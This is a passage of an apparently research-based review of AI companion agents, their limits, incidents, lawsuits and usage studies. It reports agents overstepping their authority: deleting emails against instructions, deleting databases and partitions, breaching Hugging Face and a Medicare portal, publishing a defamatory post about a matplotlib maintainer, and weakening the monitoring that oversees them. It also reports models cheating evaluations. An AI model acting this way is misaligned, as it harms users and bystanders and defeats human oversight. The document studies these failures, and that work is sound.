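The same refusal can have quite different consequences. Suppose Ruth turns down an offer from each of four agents.

When a user declines a mini-game in N.E.K.O, the code makes the program wait longer before inviting them again. The wait is temporary and applies only to mini-game invitations, so it does not affect whether the companion sends other messages.

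In Leon, a model first checks whether Ruth's reply was a refusal. If it labels the reply a refusal, the program makes similar suggestions less often and leaves longer gaps between them. This limit is firm, but it depends on the model's interpretation. If Ruth says "maybe later", the model could treat a postponement as a refusal, or a polite refusal as a postponement.

GAIA's prompt includes an instruction not to repeat an offer the user has declined. Feng and colleagues found no code that would prevent a repeat, so preventing one depends on the model following that instruction.

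Miru adds Ruth's response to its records of how the relationship has developed. It might record that she has become more distant when she was only tired. That note could influence how the companion treats her for months, and Feng and colleagues found no code that shows it to her. Of the four outcomes, this one would be the hardest for her to correct, because she may not know about the error.

### Enforced and requested limits

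Code applies an enforced limit whatever the model outputs, while a requested limit is an instruction in the prompt, which the model may follow, misunderstand or overlook. The same rule can take either form. OpenClaw's template includes an instruction to stay quiet at night, but the owner can also set active hours for a scheduled job, and the program won't run the job outside those hours. The default personality file has an instruction for the agent to tell the user if it changes the file, whereas Wilson and colleagues gave their agents no permission to write to the file.

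Instructions do influence agents. Wilson and colleagues ran thirteen OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and varied one part of the configuration at a time. The average length of a post or comment ranged from 9 to 261 words with different personality files, but only from 66 to 93 with different operating rules. Telling an agent to be cautious did not reliably narrow what it did. Two agents had rules requiring them to check each action for accuracy and safety before going ahead. One, which also had no memory, took part in eleven communities, and the other, which kept its memory, took part in four. The agent with default settings took part in eight. However, the researchers tested only one agent per configuration, so some of these differences may be chance, and posting on a social network is different from keeping one person company.

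*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether requested limits hold, using agents that carry out tasks. In one example, a user asks an agent to clean up her inbox but to get approval before deleting anything. After many unrelated exchanges, she asks it to continue. The test cases included no attempts to trick the model. In 11.5% of them, GPT-5.5 obeyed a constraint when the user had just restated it but broke the same constraint when it appeared only earlier in the conversation.

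Even a small chance of a lapse matters for an agent that wakes often. If the chance is at least ε on every occasion, the chance of at least one lapse in n occasions is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose that an agent wakes every half hour and has a 1% chance each time of breaking an instruction. Over 48 wake-ups, the chance of at least one lapse is about 38%. (The 1% is invented, and the real figure would depend on the model and the instruction.)

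Enforced limits can fail too, because they cover only the situations that the developer anticipated. If Ruth blocks outgoing email but lets the agent run commands on her computer, it may be able to send a message another way. Limits also block useful help, since an agent that can never write to Ruth's sister can't help Ruth arrange a visit with her.

Ruth would have to inspect the settings or test the limit deliberately to find out which kind it is. If she gets no messages overnight, the program may have blocked one, the model may have followed an instruction, or the timer may have failed. Asking the agent won't tell her which, because its answer is also generated and the model may have no access to the code around it. Feng and colleagues propose that developers mark each behaviour as enforced, requested or a default, so that people can trace an unwanted act to whoever made the relevant choice.

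### People who built their own companions

The ten women in the second study by Feng and colleagues understood the mechanisms they had set up, such as wake-up timers, but still experienced the agent as an independent other rather than a machine carrying out their settings. One had once mentioned in passing a school she regretted not attending. After a scheduled wake-up, her agent searched the school's website without being asked. She was moved that it had returned to something so personal. When the interviewer asked whether it mattered that a program had triggered this, she said it didn't, because "waking him up was programmed" but he had decided for himself what to do next.

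Her distinction matches the code fairly well. Programs such as pulse start the model without specifying its next step, and Feng and colleagues argue that people perceive autonomy in that open choice. Nobody had specified the search, but her remark, the search tool she had provided and the model's training all helped to produce it, so crediting the agent alone leaves out part of the explanation.

Other users are more sceptical. In *Observable Social Life Spaces* (2026), a study of how people interpret an agent that appears to have a life between conversations, participants who knew more about AI often dismissed that life as scripted, and one called it "just a written setting". The builders also knew a good deal about how their agents worked, so knowledge alone can't explain the difference. They had chosen to maintain a relationship with the agent, and most considered it a romantic partner.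 Technical skill isn't necessary for the experience. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) describes users on commercial platforms who took a companion's request for "memory documents", records of their relationship, as a sign of self-preservation.

The interviews also bear on whether attachment leads people to give up control. One woman deleted much of her system prompt, the standing instructions to the model, after the agent strongly suggested that the prompt was too controlling. Another went to considerable trouble to connect an email tool so that her agent could write to pen pals privately. She regarded this privacy as part of the agent's own life, but it also meant that the agent might write to real people without her review. Attachment could also lead people to set limits. The same woman didn't want to give the agent a camera, partly because she wanted to look her best in front of her partner.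 Another woman let her agent act freely in most matters but required it to ask before paying for a takeaway.

Owners set some of the firmer limits after something had gone wrong. After one agent altered files on its owner's computer and disrupted its own messaging connection, she restricted it to read-only access. Another disclosed its owner's occupation in a forum post. She had it delete and revise the post, but she relied on an understanding that it would generally consult her, and Feng and colleagues couldn't establish whether any code enforced this. Two participants grew tired of repairs that didn't last. One began to use a different model more, and the other stopped using her companion for a while.

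These accounts show that someone can understand an agent's mechanism and still feel that it chooses, but not how often this happens. Feng and colleagues recruited on a single social media platform and invited only people who appeared to have a sustained relationship with their agent, so someone who had built the same system and felt nothing for it would not have qualified. The sample included no men, and the researchers did not independently verify what participants said about their configurations.

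### Checking a companion's account of itself

Companion agents often make claims about how they work, such as telling a user that they remember them or have changed through knowing them. Ikeda and Ishikawa had built Lita, so they could compare such claims with its code, its complete logs and the nine users' questionnaire answers.

Lita kept facts about each user, observations about their habits, and first-person notes about itself. The observations and notes were supposed to build up into settled knowledge. Each started with a confidence of 0.3, and when a new entry resembled an old one, the program was meant to raise the old entry's confidence by 0.1 instead of storing a duplicate. It counted two entries as similar if they shared at least three words, which it identified by splitting the text at spaces. But Lita wrote in Japanese, which doesn't normally put spaces between words, so the program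 treated each entry as a single word. It never found a match, and in 586 entries the confidence never changed.

When a store was full, Lita deleted the entry with the lowest confidence. Because this fault left all the entries tied, it deleted the oldest one instead. It discarded 73.6% of its observations about users, and tended to discard a larger share for people who talked more. It kept 12 of 61 observations about the most talkative user and 10 of 15 about the least talkative.

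The table compares four claims with the records. Percentages in the second column show the average rating as a share of the scale, so 50% is the midpoint.

| Claim about Lita | Users' response | What the records showed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is sensitive to sound | 72% | Words about sound appeared in 18% of its unprompted messages and 3.5% of users' messages | Supported as a habit of speech |
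| It remembers past conversations | 67% | It kept all 253 facts and retrieved 39 of them more than once | Supported |
| It understands the user's interests | 50% | It discarded most observations and never reinforced any | The planned learning never ran, but partial understanding is possible |
| It changes and grows through conversations | 1 of 9 agreed | It never consolidated its notes about itself | The planned process never ran, and change by another route remains possible |

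Ikeda and Ishikawa explain the pattern by what users can observe. A user can hear that Lita keeps talking about sounds and notice when it recalls something she said, but she can't tell when the program has discarded an observation. Lita's users could list what it had stored about them, but the list did not show what was missing. They suggest that a few successful recalls may lead people to trust parts of the memory that don't work.

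The study can't confirm this interpretation. The questionnaire was anonymous, so Ikeda and Ishikawa could not check whether the users who lost the most observations felt least understood. The nine users were also the researchers' colleagues, and most of their sessions lasted under five minutes, which may be enough to explain why few felt close to Lita.

It is also unclear what a working version would have learned. Ikeda and Ishikawa replayed the agent's notes about itself, using a language model to judge which notes were similar, and about a quarter merged. But when two people judged a sample of the same pairs, they agreed on which notes were redundant hardly more than chance would predict.

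The audit also shows that reading code without running it can mislead. Lita's source contained a function for merging memories that never found a match, and another for weekly consolidation that no other part of the program called. Someone who only read the code could easily have listed both as features. Ikeda and Ishikawa recommend that developers of such agents routinely report how many memories the program writes, merges and discards.

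## Incident records and lawsuits

An agent's code and settings show what it can do, but evidence of what agents have done comes from press reports, posts by the people affected, companies' disclosures and court filings. Reports of deleted files and unwanted purchases mostly concern agents. In the best-documented cases where families have linked a death to a user's attachment to an AI, the AI was a chatbot.

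### A taxonomy of 695 incidents

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 incidents by what broke down between an AI system and the people using or encountering it. They drew on two public repositories, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incident Database, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. Each record summarises a publicly reported case and links to the coverage. They searched for 98 products that they had judged to be agents, for records with an "agentic" tag, and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they checked the remaining 950 candidates against the source reports and rejected 255 in which the system was not an agent, it had caused no actual harm, or the harm arose elsewhere, for example in a dispute over training data.

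The researchers checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records this search had not picked up and found that 23 belonged in the collection. At that rate, the collection is missing about 230 relevant incidents. All 23 fitted the existing categories, so the gaps probably affect the counts more than the categories.

Wang and colleagues define an agent broadly enough to include Replika, Amazon's Alexa and Tesla's Autopilot, and classify the incidents by autonomy. In a low-autonomy incident, a person took part in each contribution the system made, as happens with an ordinary chatbot. In a high-autonomy incident, the system led the work and the person only delegated it, approved proposals or observed the results. The researchers coded 453 incidents as low-autonomy and 242 as high-autonomy. Two of them independently coded a fifth of the collection and agreed almost perfectly on the autonomy level.

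The researchers derived the twelve failure modes by describing what had gone wrong in 200 of the incidents, grouping similar descriptions, and revising the groups over more than sixteen rounds. One incident can count under several modes.

| Stage | Failure mode | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear role: people don't know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what capacity it acts | 63 | 25 |
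| During interaction | Unclear provenance: they can't tell where information came from or whether a person checked it | 184 | 40 |
| During interaction | Limited visibility: they can't see what the system is doing, has done or plans to do | 19 | 19 |
| During interaction | Insufficient control: they can't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 45 | 36 |
| During interaction | Boundary violation: it does more, or reaches further, than the user asked | 170 | 91 |
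| When wrong | Undetected failure: nobody notices an error before it affects later steps or other people | 114 | 38 |
| When wrong | No timely intervention: the failure is visible, but nobody has time to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| When wrong | Failed intervention: an attempt to stop it or hand over to a person doesn't work | 25 | 17 |
| When wrong | No effective repair: nobody can undo the damage or put it right | 22 | 20 |
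| Over time | Behavioural drift: it moves away from its role or from what the user wants | 43 | 13 |
| Over time | Overextended authority: permission for one purpose spreads to others | 16 | 28 |
| Over time | Dependency: the user comes to depend on it for support, judgment or tasks | 49 | 5 |

Every failure mode occurs at both levels of autonomy. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly reflect their method, because two thirds of the incidents they used to build the categories were low-autonomy. Starting with agent incidents alone might have produced different categories.

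### How autonomy changes a failure

The same failure, a user not seeing what an agent does, can look quite different at the two levels. A woman in Portland missed a single action when her Alexa recorded a private conversation and sent it to one of her husband's employees. She found out only because the employee told the couple. A user of Claude Cowork, an agent that works on the user's own files, asked it to tidy a desktop and couldn't see which files it was removing. By the time the user could see the problem, a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared.

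Boundary violations differ in a similar way. When an Asian student asked the image tool Playground AI to make her headshot look more professional, it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. The result was offensive, but she could discard it. When a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs near him, it bought a dozen for about $31 with his card.

An agent with an unclear role can mislead more people at once when it occupies an official position. Chatbots on Meta's AI Studio told users that they were licensed therapists, and users who believed this might act on it. A support agent at the coding company Cursor, which answered customers as "Sam", explained a login fault by citing a company policy that did not exist. Customers took this as the company's position, and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions.

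An agent's mistakes are harder to repair than a chatbot's false statements because they often change things outside the conversation. Microsoft Copilot falsely described a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on. Microsoft was able to remove the statement, although the removal lasted only three days. Google's Antigravity agent was trying to clear one project's cache when it deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the data largely failed. Another agent, while exploring a gym's booking system, cancelled the waitlist place of a member who had no connection to the agent, then reported that it couldn't restore the place.

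Wang and colleagues attribute these differences to how long a system runs between points of human involvement. A longer interval gives the system more time to turn an error into an action. The interval can also be too short for anyone to intervene. For example, a Cursor coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds.

An approval rule doesn't always stop an agent from acting without supervision. In December 2025, Amazon's Kiro coding agent inherited an engineer's elevated access while working on a bug, which let it bypass a requirement that two people approve changes to live systems. It decided to delete and rebuild the environment, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for roughly 13 hours. The requirement was enforced, but it applied to the engineer's role, and the agent had that role's permissions.

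The collection spans 2016 to 2026, and most of the high-autonomy cases come from the later years, so the newer systems differ from the older ones in capability and purpose as well as autonomy. Collecting more incidents of the same kind would not fix this weakness in the comparison. Wang and colleagues propose testing one model on one task under several configurations (see "Tests run on models and agents").

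### Dependency with and without autonomy

Only five of the 54 dependency incidents are high-autonomy. The dependency category combines emotional dependency with dependency on a system's judgment or actions, and the two develop differently.

The cases of emotional harm developed through conversation. Over six weeks, a Belgian man came to depend on Eliza, a chatbot on the Chai platform, and withdrew from the people around him. According to the reports, the chatbot reinforced his climate anxiety and encouraged ideas of self-sacrifice, and he later died by suicide. Eliza had no tools and could not act outside the chat. Wang and colleagues conclude that repeated conversation is enough to produce this kind of emotional dependency, even without autonomy.

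People can come to depend on an agent's judgment when it routinely succeeds. The main high-autonomy example is a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot regularly for months and posted videos praising it. On his final trip, the system was engaged for 37 of 41 minutes. His hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings, and the car drove under a lorry crossing the highway. He was still responsible for supervising the car, but months without trouble had given him little reason to do so. An agent that handles someone's mail correctly for months could similarly give them little reason to check its work.

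Users can also rely on the judgment of an AI system that doesn't act autonomously. The parents of a 31-year-old woman in Seattle, who died of an epileptic seizure in February 2026, sued OpenAI in October. They blame her death on ChatGPT's advice about her medication. In her chat logs, the chatbot reportedly encouraged her to reduce the dose and drew up a plan for doing so. If that account is right, she left a medical judgment to a system that could only answer questions.

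These incidents show that emotional dependency doesn't require autonomy. They don't show whether autonomy makes it worse, as the arguments about possessive companions and heartbeats imply. The way incidents are coded makes this hard to determine. Suppose a companion remembers months of confidences and sends the first message every evening, and its user always replies. Because she takes part in every exchange, the incident would probably be coded as low-autonomy, even though the companion had two of the features that worry critics. Wang and colleagues note that incident reports rarely record persistence or background activity well enough to code them. None of the dependency cases they describe in detail involves a companion with a heartbeat.

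The counts can't show whether dependency is more common at low or high autonomy, because nobody knows how many people used each kind of system. If low-autonomy systems had fifty times as many users (an invented ratio), then 49 incidents at low autonomy and 5 at high autonomy would make dependency about five times as common per user at high autonomy, the opposite of what the raw numbers suggest. Journalists are also more likely to report a death than a user who slowly gives up her friends. For these reasons, Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion about how often any failure occurs in use.

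### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. It was responding to an issue labelled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, recognised the submission as AI-generated and closed it. The agent replied with a link to a blog post about his "gatekeeping behavior" and told him that his prejudice was hurting the project (quoted in Willison, 2026). The post was about 1,100 words long and included false claims about him. The agent later published an apology.

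The person who says they ran the agent came forward anonymously. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, reproduces their statement. The operator had set up the agent as a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software, and had told it to create scheduled reminders to find projects, propose changes and answer comments. The agent also kept a blog so that the operator could read about its work without receiving messages. When it did report a comment, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared. After the agent reported the negative reaction, the operator told it to act more professionally, and left it running for six days after the attack.

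The agent's personality file contained no instruction to harm anyone. It did include instructions to have strong opinions and not to "stand down", and it described the agent as a "scientific programming God". Like OpenClaw's default, it also included an invitation for the agent to revise the file. The operator doesn't know when some of the more combative lines appeared, so Shambaugh leaves open whether the operator or the agent wrote them.

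He puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a person wrote it while posing as an AI. As evidence of autonomy, he cites a continuous 59-hour run of activity and long posts that appeared too quickly for someone to have written them by hand. But nobody has verified the operator's identity or seen full logs, and the operator could have sent the agent messages throughout. The statement contains the words "I did tell it what to say", though the context suggests that a "not" is missing. These odds are the judgment of one well-informed person who was also the target.

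404 Media argued that such agents were being overhyped, and pointed to people posing as bots on Moltbook. It also reported that Ars Technica had withdrawn an article about the affair over quotes fabricated by AI. A repository that relied on that article could have passed the fabricated quotes on to researchers.

If Shambaugh's preferred explanation is right, the operator's configuration contributed heavily to the attack. The operator had ordered the agent not to ask, and nothing required a person to approve a post before it went online. If the operator instead directed the attack, the case is an example of a person using an agent against someone else, and is little evidence of what agents do when left alone. Either way, the attack harmed Shambaugh, who had never chosen to use the agent.

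### The mailbox

In the same month, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an OpenClaw agent to her own inbox. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but on her real inbox it started deleting emails. She repeatedly told it to stop, without effect. Fortune (2026) quotes her as saying, "I couldn't stop it from my phone." She ran to the computer that hosted the agent and, according to Wang and colleagues, ended the process there.

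The agent likely lost Yue's instruction during context compaction, in which the program condenses a long conversation to make room for new material. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records this explanation as Yue's account. The instruction could only work while its text was available to the model, but a permission to read mail and not delete it would have still applied after compaction. Yue could learn little about this risk from weeks of success on the test inbox, because that smaller inbox may never have filled the conversation enough to trigger compaction.

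The records differ on the damage. TechBriefly and Wang and colleagues put the loss at more than 200 emails, and Wang and colleagues add that it was irreversible. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary, gives the figure as "hundreds", while the AI Incident Database's entry describes an agent that "tried" to delete emails. All of these accounts are based on what Yue posted, so having several of them doesn't make any version more certain. In all of them, she gave an instruction, the agent acted against it, and messages from her phone did not stop it.

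### OpenAI's disclosures

OpenAI reported a series of incidents in 2026 involving more capable agents. Several occurred during the company's own training, testing or internal work, and none of those described here involved a companion. In July, OpenAI acknowledged in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that a model trained for long tasks had failed in new ways during limited internal use. Its pre-deployment tests had missed these failures, so the company paused access and built new tests. It explained that persistence helps a model with hard problems but also gives it more chances to take unwanted actions.

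In several cases, someone outside OpenAI reported the incident first. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed a breach of its systems on 16 July. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, and soon learned that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI staff said at Black Hat, a security conference, that the activity leading up to the breach had begun in May, and the company's investigation found that the main part of the attack began on 8 July. In a separate case, according to OpenAI, the testing firm Irregular told the company that a misconfigured test had given models access to the public internet. One fictional target had the same name as a real site, which the test reached by mistake.

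After a press report exposed a further incident, OpenAI replied that it had considered the case similar to ones it had already shared. It also admitted that neither it nor other developers had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended (quoted in Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). In September it published six incidents, the first under a new disclosure framework, according to Forlini (2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Fried and Sabin (2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*) report that it was also introducing a new process for raising safety issues internally. OpenAI has separately disclosed that some agents weakened the monitoring meant to oversee them.

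In the best-known disclosure, officials told Health Tech World that an OpenAI agent had accessed the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, during a health research task in June 2026 (*OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*, 2026). The portal offers public figures, but the Australian government said the agent had also reached non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026).

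Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) sets out what OpenAI and the Australian government had each said by late September. OpenAI admitted that the model had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called this a hack and alleged that the agent had also written files to an internal server. Forensic investigators were still examining that allegation, and OpenAI's published account did not confirm it. Both sides said there was no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's personal records. The direct harm may therefore have been small, but for 84 days OpenAI did not tell the government that there was anything to investigate. OpenAI may not be responsible for every delay, since Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts show delays in Canberra.

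In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents involving financial, medical and government data. It classed two as "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The number of published incidents is a poor measure of how often OpenAI's agents misbehave, because it excludes incidents the company has not found or has chosen not to publish. It also can't be compared with another developer's number unless both developers search equally hard and use the same threshold.

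*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list by the evaluation organisation METR, has the same problem. It includes 24 cases from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. A company that publishes detailed reports will look worse in such a list than one that publishes nothing. METR's own evaluators had also found more than 100 solutions in which a model cheated, but they listed only those that seemed most interesting after a quick review.

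### Garcia and Raine

Lawsuits can reveal evidence that companies and families would otherwise keep private, such as chat logs. But the allegations in a complaint and the defendant's answer are each one side's account, and a court makes findings of fact only later, if the case gets that far. Neither of the two best-known lawsuits over emotional attachment to a chatbot has produced a finding about what caused the death.

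*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who started using Character.AI in April 2023. Over ten months he formed an intense romantic attachment to one of its chatbots and withdrew from family and friends, although his mother, Megan Garcia, tried to limit his use. He died by suicide in February 2024. Garcia's lawsuit alleged that the company had marketed an untested product without adequate safeguards, and that the chatbot had fuelled an "obsessive attachment" and kept up its romantic role after he expressed suicidal thoughts.

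In May 2025, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, writing that she was "not prepared" at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they could support a claim, so her ruling didn't establish that the chatbot had contributed to Setzer's death. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so no jury will hear the evidence. They did not publish the terms. Companies settle for many reasons, including cost and publicity, so the settlement can't be read as an admission.

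Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, that April. The case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, is still pending in the San Francisco Superior Court. According to the complaint, Adam first used ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding suicidal thoughts to it by November. His parents allege that it presented itself as understanding him better than his family did, discouraged him from telling his mother, and gave him harmful information. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring repeatedly flagged his messages but no one acted, and that the company had removed a safeguard that would have ended such conversations.

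OpenAI called the death devastating and denied responsibility. In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, it said that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to crisis resources and people he trusted. It also said that he had got around warnings by presenting his questions as fiction, had suffered from suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, and had sought information elsewhere. The company argued that his use broke its terms. Outside the case, OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken over a long conversation, but it hasn't conceded that this explains what happened to Adam.

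The two accounts are partly compatible, since the chat logs could contain both a hundred referrals to help and messages that discouraged him from seeking it. A court can establish from the logs which messages he received. It is harder to establish what would have happened without them, because distress may lead someone to talk to a chatbot more, and his condition may worsen for other reasons at the same time. Earlier suicidal thoughts don't settle the question in OpenAI's favour, because a product can make an existing risk worse. California courts generally ask whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, which need not be the only cause. Even a finding for the family would concern one boy and would not establish the risk to other users.

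Since August 2025, other families have sued OpenAI over deaths by suicide, and a father has sued Google over the death of Jonathan Gavalas, aged 36. The complaint alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot convinced Gavalas that he was on a covert mission to free his sentient AI wife. If this is true, it would be a far more serious case of the protectiveness that Knox and colleagues feared. Lawsuits are a poor guide to how common such experiences are, because they mostly follow severe harm, and a family without access to the chat logs may never learn that it had grounds to sue. The deaths have also prompted legislation (see "How regulators identify and assess these harms").

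### A journey to meet a persona

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment, exchanged romantic messages with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona from Meta. It repeatedly told him that it was real and gave him an address in New York where they could meet. In March 2025 he set out for the address, though his family tried to talk him out of it. He fell in New Jersey while hurrying for a train and died of his injuries after three days on life support.

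The link between the chatbot's messages and his journey is clearer than the link between any message and a suicide, because he was travelling to meet the woman the messages described. The fall was an accident that nobody could have predicted from the messages. Wang and colleagues classify the incident as a low-autonomy case of unclear role. The chatbot could not act outside the conversation, and the danger came from a false claim that he believed and acted on. Reminders that chatbots are not people might have protected another user, but he had been having episodes of confusion since early that year, and his family's warnings hadn't been enough.

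## Chat records and surveys of people who already use these systems

Incident reports and lawsuits mostly concern people who came to serious harm. To learn about other users, researchers read conversations, analyse online posts and ask people about their lives. Chats are usually private, so researchers lack the large data sets they have for social media (Lindahl, 2026, *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*). They depend on donated chats, companies' analyses of their own logs, and public posts. All the studies below concern chatbots except one of people who run OpenClaw agents, which did not examine companionship.

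### Overreliance and harm in donated conversations

Nguyen and colleagues looked for emotional overreliance in real conversations with Character.AI and Replika. Of the 303 adult users in an earlier survey, 167 agreed to share their chats. The researchers excluded people who sent only screenshots, and also removed 41 transcripts that were purely role-play, which left 114 transcripts from 110 people.

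The researchers coded the transcripts with their Taxonomy of Relational Risks, which lists 14 behaviours associated with overreliance, such as turning to the AI for comfort, and separately lists 35 relational harms, such as distress, loss of autonomy and damage to a marriage. Three to five people coded each transcript, and a label counted only if a majority of them applied it. The researchers recorded a harm only if the conversation linked it to the AI, so they did not record one when a user told a chatbot he was upset about losing his job.

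Nguyen and colleagues keep reliance and harm apart to study how the two are related. If they counted attachment as a harm, every attached user would be harmed by definition, and nobody could find out how often attachment leads to harm. Harm can also occur without overreliance. One man told his Replika that his wife of 20 years had been unfaithful, and it asked his name. A reply like that could hurt someone who had never relied on a chatbot.

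At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 72 of the 114 transcripts (63.2%), but in only 1,243 of the 12,726 user messages (9.8%). Five transcripts accounted for 60.7% of those messages. The coders found a relational harm in 12 transcripts (10.5%). The table shows eight of the behaviours.

| Behaviour | Transcripts, out of 114 | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the AI as a genuine companion | 58 | 457 |
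| Sharing one's private life | 35 | 608 |
| Trusting its personal advice | 22 | 201 |
| Depending on it for comfort | 16 | 178 |
| Letting it judge emotional questions | 13 | 87 |
| Claiming that only the AI can meet a need | 5 | 16 |
| Seeing no need to talk to other people | 5 | 5 |
| Returning compulsively | 1 | 1 |

The 63.2% is therefore not the share of people who rely on a chatbot too much. Nguyen and colleagues do not consider the two most common behaviours harmful. The behaviours closest to their definition of overreliance, which emphasises compulsion and exclusivity, were rare. But transcripts are poor evidence of compulsion, which shows in when and how often someone opens the app. Only 63 people's files had usable timestamps, and half of those covered about two and a half hours or less, so most of the data can't show how a relationship develops over months.

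At least 60 of the 72 transcripts with an overreliance behaviour contained no recorded harm. The researchers often found both in the other 12. One user felt that her chatbot blamed her for problems with her boyfriend but kept asking for its advice. Some of this overlap comes from the taxonomy, because "dependency" is on the list of harms and "emotional dependence" is on the list of behaviours. Some of the harms are also debatable. One woman who couldn't afford a therapist despaired after her chatbot encouraged her to see one.

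Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether language models could find the behaviours automatically. They ran three open models (Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7) on their own machines to keep the chats private. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one set-up reached an F1 score of 0.70, their threshold for satisfactory detection. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged messages that are real cases, with recall, the share of real cases that the detector finds. Every set-up missed all six examples of the other two behaviours, seeing no need to talk to others and returning compulsively.

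These scores would fall sharply in real use. The researchers tested each detector on sets with one positive example for every four negatives, but most of the behaviours are far rarer. Suppose a detector finds 90% of exclusivity claims and wrongly flags 5% of other messages (both figures are invented). In the test sets, about 82% of its flags would be correct. In the full collection, it would find about 14 of the 16 real cases but raise more than 600 false alarms, so only about 2% of its flags would be correct. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a false alarm could disrupt a relationship that someone finds supportive, and that the monitoring could become surveillance. They suggest mild responses, such as asking users what they think before the AI gives its opinion.

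### What companies find in their own logs

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or over a million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. It found such signs in 0.03% of messages. An OpenAI study published in March 2025 searched more than three million conversations for emotional cues and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the cues, much as five transcripts did in the donated chats. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*, which summarizes that study and a related trial, reports that both linked ChatGPT use to less loneliness but also to less contact with other people and greater dependence.

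Anthropic's study of "disempowerment", published in January 2026, is closer to what this text calls cognitive reliance. The researchers used a model to search about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could leave a user with false beliefs, with value judgments that weren't her own, or with actions she wouldn't otherwise have chosen, such as sending her partner a message exactly as Claude wrote it. They found severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgments in about 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. They also found severe attachment to Claude in about 1 in 1,200. These are rates of potential harm, since the researchers usually couldn't see what people did afterwards. Users tended to rate the potentially disempowering conversations more favourably than others, which supports the concern that training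 models on user approval could encourage such conversations.

The companies' rates are hundreds of times lower than the 63.2% in the donated chats, but the figures don't conflict. OpenAI and Anthropic counted all kinds of use, including programming and homework, and looked for strong signs. Nguyen and colleagues studied people who use companion apps and counted a transcript if it contained even one mild instance. The rate also depends on whether it is a share of users or of conversations. If one user in ten shows attachment in one of every hundred conversations, and everyone has the same number of conversations, the rate is 10% of users but 0.1% of conversations.

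Only the companies can study everyone who uses their products, which avoids the problem that people who donate their chats may not be typical users. But the companies also choose the definitions and classifiers, and they have a commercial interest in finding a low rate of harm. Outsiders can't check the results against the conversations.

### Companionship, disclosure and well-being

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, August 2026) studied whether people who use a chatbot for companionship are better or worse off. The team, mostly at Stanford, surveyed 1,131 adult Character.AI users in the United States, 237 of whom also donated chats. They measured well-being with six items on topics such as life satisfaction, mood and loneliness.

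The share of users who seek companionship depends on how it is measured. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "partner". Among users who donated chats, 92.9% had at least one companionship-type conversation. Some of these conversations may be fiction, because the site was built for role-play.

Using chatbots for companionship was associated with lower well-being on all three measures of such use. The regression coefficients were −0.48 for naming companionship as the main reason for use, −0.32 for describing the chatbot as a companion and −0.27 for the share of companionship-type chats. Intensive use in general was associated with higher well-being in the survey data (0.27), but not in the donated chats. People's purposes therefore seem to matter more than how much they use chatbots. The survey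 model explained only about 14% of the variation in well-being, even with age, gender and relationship status included.

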